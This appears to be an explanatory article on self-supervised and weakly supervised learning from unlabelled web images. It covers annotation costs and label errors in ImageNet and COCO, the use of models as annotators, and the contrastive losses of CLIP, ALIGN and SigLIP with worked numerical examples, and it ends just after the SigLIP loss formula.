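# Self-supervised learning on unlabelled web data, and the limits of learning without labels

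## What is self-supervised learning, and what counts as unlabelled?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on answers taken from the data itself, rather than on labels supplied by people. A researcher might cover part of a photograph and train the network to fill the gap, or remove a word from a sentence and train the network to guess it. A program can then check the guess against the original. This matters because the web holds billions of images, but a labelled collection grows only as fast as people can look at each picture and decide what it shows. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) credits the approach with the success of large language models and reports that in computer vision it has matched, and in some cases beaten, training on labels.

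A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called parameters, start as random numbers and are adjusted by training. An encoder is a network that takes in an image or a text and outputs a list of numbers, called the input's representation (also its "embedding" or "features"). ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 numbers per image. The individual numbers need not mean anything, but the similarity between lists matters. A good encoder gives similar lists to two photos of dogs and dissimilar lists to a dog and a lorry. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

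Where the lists end up depends on the training objective, or loss, a formula that turns the network's answer on each example into a penalty. If the task is to name what a photo shows, the usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct name. For a photo of a dog, a probability of 0.9 for "dog" gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training makes many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that lowers the penalty.

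Researchers usually choose a training task for the encoder it produces. They call the long first stage of training pretraining, and any later use of the encoder, such as finding cars in street scenes, a downstream task. In *VirTex*, Desai and Johnson (2020) trained a network to write captions for photos, then discarded the half that wrote the captions and used the image encoder to classify images, detect objects and trace their outlines.

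### One photo of a dog, three training signals

Suppose a photo shows a wet brown dog on a beach. In supervised learning, a researcher pays a worker to label it from a fixed list of categories. The worker chooses "dog", and the network is trained to output "dog". The label is clean, but it carries no information about the beach or the wet fur, and the network is trained only to make the distinctions on the list.

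Now suppose the owner had posted the photo online with the words "Biscuit after her first swim". The owner wasn't labelling the picture for a machine, and the word "dog" does not appear. Training on text like this is weakly supervised learning, in which the signal comes with the data and describes it only loosely. In *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data* (2015), Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues trained networks to predict the words that users of the photo site Flickr had attached to some 99 million pictures. Of six pictures they drew at random, one came with the text "plane approaching zrh", and another with a complaint that the photographer's old camera was heavy to carry. The features the networks learned still did about as well on other vision tasks as features from a network trained on hand-labelled images. A network learns little from one noisy caption, but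 over millions of photos the word "plane" appears with planes more often than with anything else.

For the self-supervised version, the researcher deletes the text and covers the dog's muzzle with a blank square. The network receives the rest of the photo and has to predict the missing patch. The original patch is the correct answer, and the penalty is the distance between it and the prediction. A network that has learned which ears and fur go with which muzzle will make better predictions, so the hope is that training on this task will teach it such patterns. Balestriero and colleagues describe many similar tasks, which the field calls pretext tasks, such as restoring colour to a greyscale image, working out how far a picture has been rotated, or giving two different crops of one photo similar representations. None of these tasks uses the word "dog", so the network may come to place dog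 photos close together without having a name for the group.

### The example of raw text

Vision researchers took this hope from language research, where it had already come true. A language model trains on raw text by predicting the next word, or a word that has been blanked out, so the text itself supplies the answers. Radford, Kim and colleagues pointed to this success in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's image-text model CLIP. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the year before, could compete with purpose-built systems on many tasks with little or no task-specific training data. They inferred that web text held more usable supervision than the carefully crowd-labelled datasets of language research, and asked whether the same could happen in vision, where pretraining on crowd-labelled photos was still standard.

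Predicting missing pieces is harder with images than with text. A language model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but there is no such list for a missing patch of fur, which has an endless range of nearly right answers. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) attribute this difficulty to the continuous nature of the visual signal in *DINOv3*, a report on an image encoder from Meta. Like the CLIP researchers, they hold up language models as the example to follow. CLIP learns from 400 million images and the text found beside them, by learning which text belongs to which image, whereas DINOv3 learns from images alone.

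### ImageNet and the three usual tests

Most papers in this literature compare encoders on ImageNet, a name used for both a large image collection and a smaller benchmark. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms. The benchmark was built for an annual contest that began in 2010. It has 1,000 categories that do not overlap and about 1.28 million training photos, each with one human-checked label. The organisers kept the test labels private, so entrants had to submit their guesses to a server. An "ImageNet accuracy" of 80% normally means that the model's first guess matched the label on 80% of held-out photos.

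Researchers cannot use this test directly on a self-supervised encoder, because the encoder outputs lists of numbers and the test requires names. They address this in three main ways, which measure different things.

In a linear probe, the researcher freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on top of it. For a representation z, the classifier scores each category with a weighted sum of the numbers in z and picks the category with the highest score. Such a simple classifier can't make up for a poor representation, which is why Radford and colleagues preferred it to retraining the whole network, which they argued can mask what pretraining failed to teach. They ran probes on 66 models across 27 datasets, and the best CLIP model beat the strongest ImageNet-trained model on 21 of them. One of its larger leads, 14.7 points, was on German traffic signs. They suspect this is because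 the ImageNet benchmark has a single category for all traffic and street signs, so training on those labels encourages a network to discard the differences between signs.

The probe uses labels, normally all 1.28 million of them on ImageNet, so the headline accuracy of a self-supervised model comes from a procedure whose last step is supervised. Some groups skip the classifier and give each new photo the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the representation, but this still requires labelled neighbours.

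Fine-tuning continues training the whole pretrained encoder on labelled examples of the downstream task. It takes the most computation and usually gives the highest accuracy. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), a study of the hidden-patch method, found that fine-tuning accuracy and linear-probe accuracy were largely uncorrelated. The masked autoencoder reached 75.8% under a linear probe, behind the 77.6% of MoCo v3, a contrastive method (one that pulls matching items together in the representation and pushes others apart). According to Balestriero and colleagues, methods that hide patches tend to outperform contrastive ones under fine-tuning. A claim that one pretraining method is better is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

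Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples at all, but it needs a model that has learned from text as well as images. For CLIP it works as follows. The researcher writes one short text per category, such as "A photo of a dog." The text encoder turns the text for category k into a representation uₖ, the image encoder turns the photo into a representation v, and the model gives category k the probability

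p(k) = exp(cos(v, uₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, uⱼ)/τ)

where cos is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the categories, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model favours the closest match. The category with the highest probability is the answer. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet this way, which equals the original ResNet-50, a network that had trained on all 1.28 million labels. With a linear classifier on CLIP's features the figure rose to 85.4%.

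Someone still has to write the category names, and the wording matters. ImageNet has one category for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine, and the word "crane" alone could mean either. Replacing bare names with the "A photo of a" template raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5.

### A dispute over the word

Researchers have never agreed on which of these kinds of learning CLIP belongs to. Radford and colleagues point out that four earlier papers all presented methods that learn from images paired with text, but described them as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively. They group all four under the name "learning from natural language supervision".

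The four papers are similar, but their text came from very different sources. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, used about 217,000 pairs of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. They called their approach "unsupervised" because the reports already existed and experts had no further work to do. Gomez, Rusiñol and colleagues (2017), in *Self-supervised learning of visual features through embedding images into text topic spaces*, took about 100,000 pictures from Wikipedia and trained a network to predict, from the picture alone, the mix of topics in the article around it. They called this "self-supervised" because the text came for "free". Joulin and colleagues, who used Flickr captions, called their approach "weakly supervised". Desai and Johnson called theirs "supervised", and theirs was the only main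 method that relied on commissioned text. Their captions came from COCO, a research dataset for which annotators wrote five descriptions of every photo.

The vocabulary therefore only partly follows the origin of the text, and its use is inconsistent. Gomez and colleagues also trained a version of their network on COCO captions to see what more specific text would do, and the score on a standard classification test rose from 48.5 to 55.4. Because people had written those captions for the dataset, they called this version "a kind of weakly supervised approach" rather than self-supervised. In another paper, captions from the same dataset count as full supervision, and Joulin and colleagues use "weakly supervised" for found text rather than commissioned text.

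Later work has not settled whether CLIP is self-supervised. Balestriero and colleagues, most of them at Meta, list it among self-supervised methods. Two years later, Siméoni and colleagues, also at Meta, class it as weakly supervised and use "self-supervised" only for learning from raw pixels.

There is a decent argument for the broader usage, which counts CLIP as self-supervised. An image-only contrastive method trains on matching pairs made of two crops from one photo, and CLIP trains on matching pairs made of a photo and its caption. The loss has the same form, and nobody labels the data for training in either case. The argument for the narrower usage is that a caption can contain human knowledge that isn't in the photo, such as the fact that the beach photo shows Biscuit's first swim, whereas a crop contains only part of the photo itself. Siméoni and colleagues also point out that whole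 fields of imaging, such as tissue slides and satellite pictures, often have no text to learn from. Radford and colleagues come close to accepting the distinction, since they count the link to language as an advantage over most "unsupervised or self-supervised" methods. The narrower usage is more informative for anyone who wants to know how much human knowledge went into a model.

The distinction also shows up in what the models learn. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO (an image-only method and the ancestor of DINOv3) with the same architecture on the same dataset. The two reached similar ImageNet accuracy, but CLIP's representations responded more to object categories and to writing inside the image, while DINO's responded more to colour and style.

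In what follows, "unlabelled" means that nobody hired a person to describe the item for training. An unlabelled image may still come with text, called found text or a found caption. Training on that text counts as weakly supervised, so CLIP is a weakly supervised model trained on unlabelled data. Under this rule, COCO captions are labels, while Flickr captions are found text. The X-ray reports are harder to classify, because hospitals paid the radiologists who wrote them. But the hospitals paid for patient care, and the reports would exist even if nobody had ever trained a network on them, so they count as found text. People still decide which unlabelled images go into the training set. For example, the DINOv3 team included the ImageNet photos without their labels.

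## What does human annotation cost, and how does it limit a dataset?

The cost of a labelled dataset depends on how many people look at each picture and how much they must record. The ImageNet and COCO papers describe their procedures in enough detail to quantify both.

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's makers took their list of categories from WordNet because it had already separated the different senses of each word. Russakovsky and colleagues report that, for the first year of the annual contest, the organisers drew categories from this list at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which is why the benchmark has 120 breeds.

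Next they collected candidate photos by typing each category's name and synonyms into several image search engines. A search engine returns a thousand images at most, so they added words from the parent category ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw batches of candidate photos beside a definition of the category and marked those that matched. Several workers judged each photo independently, with more people needed for harder categories. Identifying a Burmese cat might take five people, while identifying an ordinary cat would take far fewer. For each category, the organisers first had at least ten people vote on a sample of photos to estimate how far to trust a given pattern of votes. They then paid for votes on each remaining photo until confidence in the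 label passed a threshold.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that workers gave a yes-or-no answer to one proposed label rather than choosing among categories, and that asking untrained people to choose among 1,000 would not be feasible. The yes-or-no format kept the task cheap, but it also gave the search query a large influence on the result. Workers could accept or reject a photo from a search for "pier" as a pier, but nobody asked them whether "suspension bridge" would fit better.

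Labelling ImageNet's full collection of 14 million images took over 25,000 people, according to *CLIP*, the web page on which OpenAI announced the model. *Towards Few-Annotation Learning in Computer Vision* (Bouniot, 2023) reports that they were paid a few cents per image. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) repeated the crowd-work stages for the 1.28 million training photos in the ImageNet benchmark, and estimated that showing every photo to ten workers, as in the original procedure, would cost 240,000 dollars, or about 19 cents per photo. Its workers selected only 86.7% of the photos that the original workers had accepted. The paper attributes the shortfall to borderline cases and to wrong labels in the original.

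### How cost rises with detail

A class label records only that a picture contains a dog. A driving system also needs the dog's location, and an image editor needs the pixels it covers. To add boxes to ImageNet, the organisers had one worker draw a single box, a second check it, and a third check that every object had one. This was cheaper than paying several people to draw the same box and comparing the results, because drawing a box takes much longer than checking one. Even so, the organisers boxed objects in only about 40% of the training photos.

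COCO went further and had workers outline each object. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes three stages of annotation for 328,000 photos of everyday scenes. In the first, eight workers per photo went through groups of categories, such as animals, and dragged an icon onto one example of each category they saw. This took about 20,000 hours. In the second, eight workers per photo marked every further example with a cross, which took about 10,000 hours. In the third, a single worker traced each object. Each outline took about 80 seconds, and there were 2.5 million to draw. Only about one worker in three passed the training task for this stage. Three to five other workers then judged every outline, and the team had the poor ones redrawn.

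Desai and Johnson used these figures to estimate the cost of annotating the 118,000 photos in COCO's training set. They then pretrained the same image network on each kind of annotation and ran a linear probe on ImageNet, so the cost can be compared with the quality of the features. The first row shows an image-only contrastive method trained on the same photos without annotations.

| Annotation | Worker hours | Minutes per photo | ImageNet linear probe |
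|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 41.1% |
| One caption | 1,300 | 0.7 | 50.2% |
| Five captions | 6,500 | 3.3 | 53.8% |
| Class labels | 11,100 | 5.6 | 46.2% |
| Outlines | 30,000 | 15.3 | 51.0% |

More detailed annotation usually costs more, but captions are an exception. A caption can mention a dog, its colour and what it is doing, yet it costs less than a set of class labels because the writer has no list to search and no boundary to trace. In *LocTex*, Liu, Stent and colleagues (2021) trained on spoken descriptions whose speakers moved a mouse over each thing as they mentioned it. They estimated that these descriptions cost 2.4 times less than class labels and 6.4 times less than outlines. Most of the expense of annotation therefore comes from precision and from checking that nothing is missing.

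Some labels are expensive because only experts can provide them. Bouniot notes that medical images need health specialists and borehole images need geophysicists. Such projects can't spread the work over thousands of people at a few cents each. Some owners of sensitive or private data also can't show it to outside workers, whatever they are willing to pay.

### What 400 million labelled images would take

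OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with found text. Giving those images class labels at COCO's rate of 5.6 minutes per photo would have taken about 37 million hours, or some 19,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

That figure assumes that COCO's whole procedure would be repeated. The 5.6 minutes are the total of many short looks by different people. They also seem to cover COCO's first two stages, since 30,000 hours for 328,000 photos scales down to roughly the 11,100 hours in the estimate. If one worker per photo only named the categories, each photo would take about 27 seconds and 400 million photos would take about 1,500 working years, but the workers would miss many more objects. The calculation also keeps COCO's short list of everyday categories, and a longer list would take longer to search.

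At ImageNet's rate of 19 cents for ten yes-or-no votes, collecting ten votes on each of 400 million photos would cost about 75 million dollars, which a large company could pay. This would confirm only one category per photo, and each photo would need a plausible category before the voting began.

### Limits that money does not remove

Annotation needs a list of categories before it can start. For COCO, Lin and colleagues combined the categories of an earlier dataset with common words for visible things, and asked children aged four to eight to name everything they saw around them. They then scored the 272 candidates themselves and kept 91, leaving out sky, grass and other things without clear boundaries. The 2014 release had outlines for only 80 categories. It omitted hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them, mirrors and windows because they were ambiguous, and desks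 because workers confused them with dining tables. What a network could learn from COCO therefore depended partly on what was practical to outline. According to OpenAI, adapting a network trained on such a list to a new task requires building a new dataset and adding a new output layer.

Adding more workers helps when people overlook things, but it can't settle disagreements about what a category means. When seven of COCO's authors labelled the same photos, they often disagreed about what was there. The team counted a category as present if any one of eight crowd workers had marked it, and removed mistakes later. Together, eight workers missed less than any single author did.

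For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, the ones researchers normally test on. The team had planned to settle the rules in advance, but had to keep rewriting them as new cases came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. At first they asked for every object in the photo, but the answer depended on how hard each annotator had looked. That may be why audits of the same photos disagree about how many contain objects from more than one category. Earlier estimates ran from 11.0% to 21.6%, and this audit's estimate is 33.3%.

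Volkov and colleagues add that majority voting reduces random mistakes but not the ones that most voters share. They cite earlier work in which one expert label was better than the average of ten crowd labels on fine-grained categories. But experts can also disagree. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a video-labelling task in which the two domain experts agreed with each other less than one of them did with a non-expert.

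### How many labels are wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test photos and found five errors, a precision of 99.7%. Later audits of the validation photos, which went through the same labelling procedure, found far more errors.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets. They used a trained model's predicted probabilities for each example to estimate how often each category was mistaken for each other one. They flagged the examples where the model's confidence in the given label fell furthest below its confidence in an alternative. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, and the label was counted as an error if fewer than three workers confirmed it. For the largest datasets, only a sample was checked.

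The model flagged 5,440 photos in ImageNet's validation set, and the workers rejected the label on 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the set. For 1,428 of these, a majority chose the model's suggested label instead. For the rest, both labels fitted, neither did, or the workers could not agree. The average error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (doodles). These rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples the model had not flagged. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports this study's estimate for ImageNet as about 20%, which does not match the study's own count.

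Volkov and colleagues checked every validation photo and found about 12% of the labels wrong. About 8% of the photos contain at least one object from the 1,000 categories, but not the one on the label. Another 3.8% contain nothing from any category. One photo labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a snake from another continent that non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. The team discovered the error by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

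The yes-or-no question probably explains part of the gap between 0.3% and 12%. Someone who sees a desert snake beside the definition of a horned viper will tend to confirm the match, and so will a second person who checks the first. The new audit has weaknesses too, because its annotators were not wildlife experts and could see models' predictions while they worked, which may have influenced them. It also covers only the validation photos, so the error rate in the training photos could be different.

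Wrong test labels affect comparisons between supervised and web-trained models because they lower some models' scores more than others. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against the old and the new labels. EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, gained 0.05 points from the correction. SigLIP and SigLIP 2, image-text models like CLIP, gained between 2 and 3 points, and three chatbot-style models that accept images gained 5 to 6. Some of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, since the new labels accept any valid object in the photo. But every model was scored the same way, so the differences between them suggest that training on ImageNet's labels also teaches a network the dataset's labelling habits. Similarly, Northcutt and colleagues found that among supervised networks, the larger ones matched the original wrong labels on mislabelled photos more often than the smaller ones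 did, and the corrected labels less often. They found that correcting the errors did not change how models ranked on the existing benchmarks, but calculated that a modest rise in the share of mislabelled photos would put a small network ahead of a larger one.

Benchmarks built to be difficult can have more label errors, because a researcher who collects the photos that models get wrong will also collect photos whose labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that at least 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test set of this kind, have a wrong label.

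### Hashtags, automatic labels and model annotators

Since human labels are this expensive and still contain errors, a researcher might accept worse labels in exchange for many more of them. Desai and Johnson describe this as putting quantity over quality and mention two very large attempts. In one, researchers trained networks on up to 3.5 billion Instagram images, using hashtags as labels. The other is JFT-300M, a Google dataset that the company's internal software labelled automatically using signals from the web. Nobody has to look at each image, so the size of the dataset no longer depends on worker hours. The labels are noisy, as the Flickr captions were. This approach removes the cost of annotating each image, but the network still learns to choose from a fixed set of outputs.

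A model can also do the annotation. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* describes a project that used a network trained on JFT-300M to relabel ImageNet's training photos with several categories each. More recent work uses general-purpose models that answer questions about images. Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, asked one such model 40 yes-or-no questions about each of 1,000 celebrity portraits, such as whether the person was wearing glasses. Its answers matched the existing human labels 79.5% of the time. The 40,000 answers cost about 4 dollars in rented computing, compared with 530 to 2,420 dollars for human annotation at published prices.

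The agreement was 97% for eyeglasses but 59% for "attractive", which has no correct answer. Two reviewers then looked at the disputed cases, and a majority vote raised the model's match rate to 89.1%. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, since its own answer was one of the votes and nobody rechecked the cases where it agreed with the original label. By the paper's numbers, the reviewers sided with the model in a little under half of the disputes, so the model and the original workers were about equally reliable where they differed.

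*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) makes a tougher comparison, between a model and trained annotators. The annotators carefully relabelled the photos in 625 ImageNet categories, then looked again at photos where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, with the competing answers shown anonymously. In about half of these cases they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own, and in the rest they kept their labels. The researchers conclude that people and models together do better than either alone, and that a model alone now does better than untrained crowd workers. The second conclusion rests more on their experience of the project than on a controlled test, but it fits the poor record of ImageNet's original labels.

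Measurements from later in 2026 are mixed on whether models can replace human annotators. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how image generators work internally, used a vision-language model as an extra rater on five labelling tasks. On four of them, it agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. On the fifth, annotators had found 114 stick-like objects in generated pictures that no longer looked like baseball bats, but the model labelled 53 of them as clear bats. With the model's answers, the effect under study would have appeared in 37.5% of the pictures instead of 87.5%. In the video-labelling study, replacing any one of four human annotators with a language model significantly lowered the panel's agreement. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that model judges missed many wrong labels, and that their errors depended on the kind of image.

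Errors of that sort are harder to remove by majority vote than a tired worker's slips, because the same model will tend to repeat them when run again. Using models as annotators also makes it difficult to test other models. Volkov and colleagues warn that if one model writes the answers for a benchmark, another model's high score may only measure how closely it resembles the first.

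## How does a model learn from images and the text found beside them?

The text found beside web images includes captions, titles and alt text, which browsers show when an image fails to load and screen readers read aloud. This text rarely names a category from a fixed list, so a network can't train on it the way it trains on the label "dog". OpenAI's CLIP instead learns from a matching task. Given a batch of images and the text found with them, it is trained to predict which text came with which image.

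### The table of similarities

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and Radford and colleagues trained both from random starting values. Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions. The encoders turn each image and caption into a list of numbers, and a small extra layer after each encoder brings the lists to the same length. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gives an N-by-N table with a row for each image and a column for each caption.

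The N cells on the diagonal hold the photos and captions that appeared together on the web. The other N² − N cells hold mismatches, made by pairing each photo with the other captions in the batch. A cell's position therefore shows whether its pair is a match, so nobody has to label the pairs.

The loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question about which caption belongs to a photo, and each column as a question about which photo belongs to a caption. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of photo i and caption j, and τ is the temperature, the loss is

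L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The left fraction is the probability the model gives to the true caption of photo i, and the right fraction is the probability it gives to the true photo of caption i. Each probability p adds a penalty of −log p, and the loss is the average penalty over all rows and columns. Researchers call this a symmetric cross-entropy loss, or InfoNCE.

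Suppose a batch has three pairs, and one of the photos shows the wet dog on the beach. Its similarity is 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with the other two. Dividing these by CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07 gives 4.29, 2.86 and 1.43, whose exponentials are 72.7, 17.4 and 4.2. The true caption's share of the total is 0.77, so the penalty for the row is −log 0.77, or 0.26.

The column can give a different penalty from the row. If the dog's caption also has a similarity of 0.25 with a photo of a swimming pool and 0.05 with a photo of a lorry, the true photo gets a probability of 0.66 and the penalty is 0.42. The caption mentions a swim, so it fits the pool photo quite well, and the row doesn't include that comparison.

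Training then adjusts both encoders to reduce these penalties. In the row, it adjusts each similarity in proportion to the model's error on that caption. It pushes the true caption's similarity up with a strength of 0.229, which is 1 minus that caption's probability, and pushes the other two down with strengths of 0.185 and 0.044, which are their probabilities. Most of the correction to the wrong captions therefore goes to the one that is harder to distinguish from the true caption.

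### What the temperature does

At a temperature of 0.01, the same three similarities become 30, 20 and 10 after division. The true caption now gets a probability of 0.99995, and the loss is close to zero. A low temperature turns small differences in similarity into near-certainty, which makes the loss large when the model favours a wrong caption. If a wrong caption were ahead of the true one by 0.10, the loss would be about 10 at a temperature of 0.01, but only about 1.6 at 0.07.

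CLIP learns the temperature along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues kept it from falling below 0.01, because lower values made training unstable.

A batch as large as CLIP's needs a lower temperature than the toy example. CLIP used 32,768 pairs per batch, so a model that guessed at random would have a loss of log 32,768, or about 10.4. If an image had a similarity of 0.30 with its true caption and 0.10 with each of the other 32,767, the loss at a temperature of 0.07 would still be about 7.5, because the thousands of small terms in the denominator add up to far more than the one large term for the true caption. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss would be below 0.0001.

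Each of these tables has more than a billion cells. CLIP trained on its 400 million pairs 32 times, in about 390,000 batches. The largest version built on a vision transformer (a network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence) took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. The only augmentation was a random square crop of the photo. OpenAI used more human judgement in choosing the 400 million pairs than the word "found" suggests.

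### Why CLIP does not predict the caption's words

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a network to predict the caption word by word from the image, much as Desai and Johnson had. Its text half used twice as much computation as its image half, and it learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a much simpler network that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of order (a "bag of words"). Switching from this simpler task to matching images with captions made learning another four times more efficient, so matching was about twelve times as efficient as predicting the caption word by word.

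The proposed explanation is that the text beside web images varies too much for its exact words to be a good training target. For example, nothing in a photo captioned "Biscuit after her first swim" shows that the dog is called Biscuit or that she had never swum before, so a network trained to write the caption uses some of its training on words it can only guess. A network trained to match images with text only has to learn that this caption fits a photo of a wet dog better than it fits 32,767 other pictures.

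The comparison measured how quickly zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose, which is only one of many possible tests and itself involves matching pictures with short texts. Caption-writing was later added back alongside the matching task, and recent work on models that answer questions about images gives it a larger role again.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Zero-shot classification reuses the matching task, with one sentence per category in place of the captions. The program stores the text encoder's output for each sentence, so classifying a new photo takes only one run of the image encoder and a comparison with the stored outputs.

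Suppose the photo of Biscuit has a similarity of 0.27 with the sentence for "dog", 0.24 with "wolf" and 0.12 with "lorry". At a temperature of 0.01, the model gives "dog" a probability of 95% and "wolf" almost all of the rest. The probabilities add up to one across the names on the list, so if the list contained only "wolf" and "lorry", the model would give "wolf" a probability of nearly 100%.

The stored lists do the same job as the weights of a linear classifier. A linear probe has to fit those weights to labelled photos, but the text encoder produces them from words. Radford and colleagues point out that training amounts to practice at producing such weights, because every batch is like a new classification task with 32,768 categories and one example of each.

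The wording of the prompt matters partly because a bare name can be ambiguous. In ImageNet, for example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. Text found beside images is also seldom a single word, so a bare name is unlike most of the encoder's training text. Adding "a type of pet" to the template helped with a dataset of pet photos, in which "boxer" means a breed of dog rather than an athlete. Putting quotation marks around the words or numbers to be recognised helped with reading text in images.

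Averaging the representations of many templates adds no computation per photo, because the program stores only the average. Together, better templates and averaging raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets, about as much as using four times the computation.

Radford and colleagues also estimated how many labelled photos a classifier needs to match CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which uses only text prompts. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image features with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled photos per category. The zero-shot classifier matched the one trained on four per category on average across 20 datasets. On ImageNet it matched the one trained on 16 per category, or 16,000 photos in total. The estimate varied widely between datasets, from less than one photo per category to 184, with a median of 5.4. They suggest that prompts work better than a few examples because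 a single photo contains many things, and nothing in it marks which of them the label refers to.

Labels still help once there are enough of them. On most datasets, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 percentage points below that of a linear classifier trained on the same features with all the available labels. The features therefore hold more information than the prompts can extract.

In 2021, CLIP's zero-shot score on ImageNet matched that of a ResNet-50 trained on labels. The best earlier attempt of this kind, from 2017, had reached only 11.5%. Much of the improvement came from scale. OpenAI estimated that CLIP probably used over a thousand times as much training computation as the 2017 system.

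### ALIGN and the price of noise

CLIP's pairs came from a search for images whose text contained one of a long list of queries. At Google, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a larger, messier collection would also work. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, they trained ALIGN on 1.8 billion images with their English alt text. They removed pornography, very small images, and text that was very short, very long or shared by more than ten images, and kept most of the rest. In one of their examples, the text beside a picture is just "thumbnail for version as of" and a date.

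ALIGN used the same loss as CLIP, with batches of 16,384 pairs. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 76.4%, against CLIP's 76.2%. With a linear classifier trained on its features, it reached 85.5%, against CLIP's 85.4%. The two models had different encoders as well as different data, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the data.

A smaller experiment by Jia and colleagues does isolate the effect of the training data. They trained one architecture on Conceptual Captions, about 3 million pairs that also came from web alt text but had been heavily filtered and rewritten, and then trained the same architecture on random samples of ALIGN's data. They tested the image features with nearest-neighbour labelling on ImageNet, and tested the matching by checking how often the model ranked the right caption first for a photo from COCO.

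| Training data | Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet | Right caption ranked first on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 48.7% | 18.9% |
| 3 million noisy pairs | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 47.9% | 15.8% |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 51.4% | 23.8% |

At equal size, the noisy set did clearly worse than the cleaned set, and its matching score was less than half as high. Doubling the noisy set nearly closed the gap, and a noisy set four times as large beat the cleaned set on both tests. Anyone who can download alt text by the billion can easily make up for the noise with more pairs. This is harder in a field such as medical imaging, where there may be no more pairs to collect.

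Adding data also helps less as the collection grows. A model trained on a random tenth of ALIGN's data (about 180 million pairs) scored 68.8% on the ImageNet test, and the same architecture trained on all 1.8 billion pairs scored 69.3%. The matching score rose more, from 52.0% to 55.4%. A smaller network gained less than a point on either test from the same increase in data, so Jia and colleagues conclude that only a large model can make full use of a very large collection.

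The ALIGN experiments also tested changes to the loss. The temperature started at 1.0 and settled at about 1/64, or 0.016, without manual tuning. Fixing it at 1/32 lowered accuracy on the ImageNet test from 64.6% to 61.2%. Using only half of the mismatched pairs in each batch lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and using a quarter lowered it by 1.3. More mismatched pairs improved accuracy, again with diminishing returns.

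### SigLIP judges each pair separately

The contrastive loss needs the whole table at once, because each probability has the sum of a full row or column underneath it. When thousands of pairs are spread over many chips, the chips have to exchange all their representations and hold a very large table in memory. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, removed the sums. Their model, SigLIP, answers a separate yes-or-no question for every cell of the table: do this photo and this caption belong together? The loss is

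L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t·sᵢⱼ + b) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and zᵢⱼ is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch. The learned number t plays the part of 1/τ in CLIP, and b is a learned bias.

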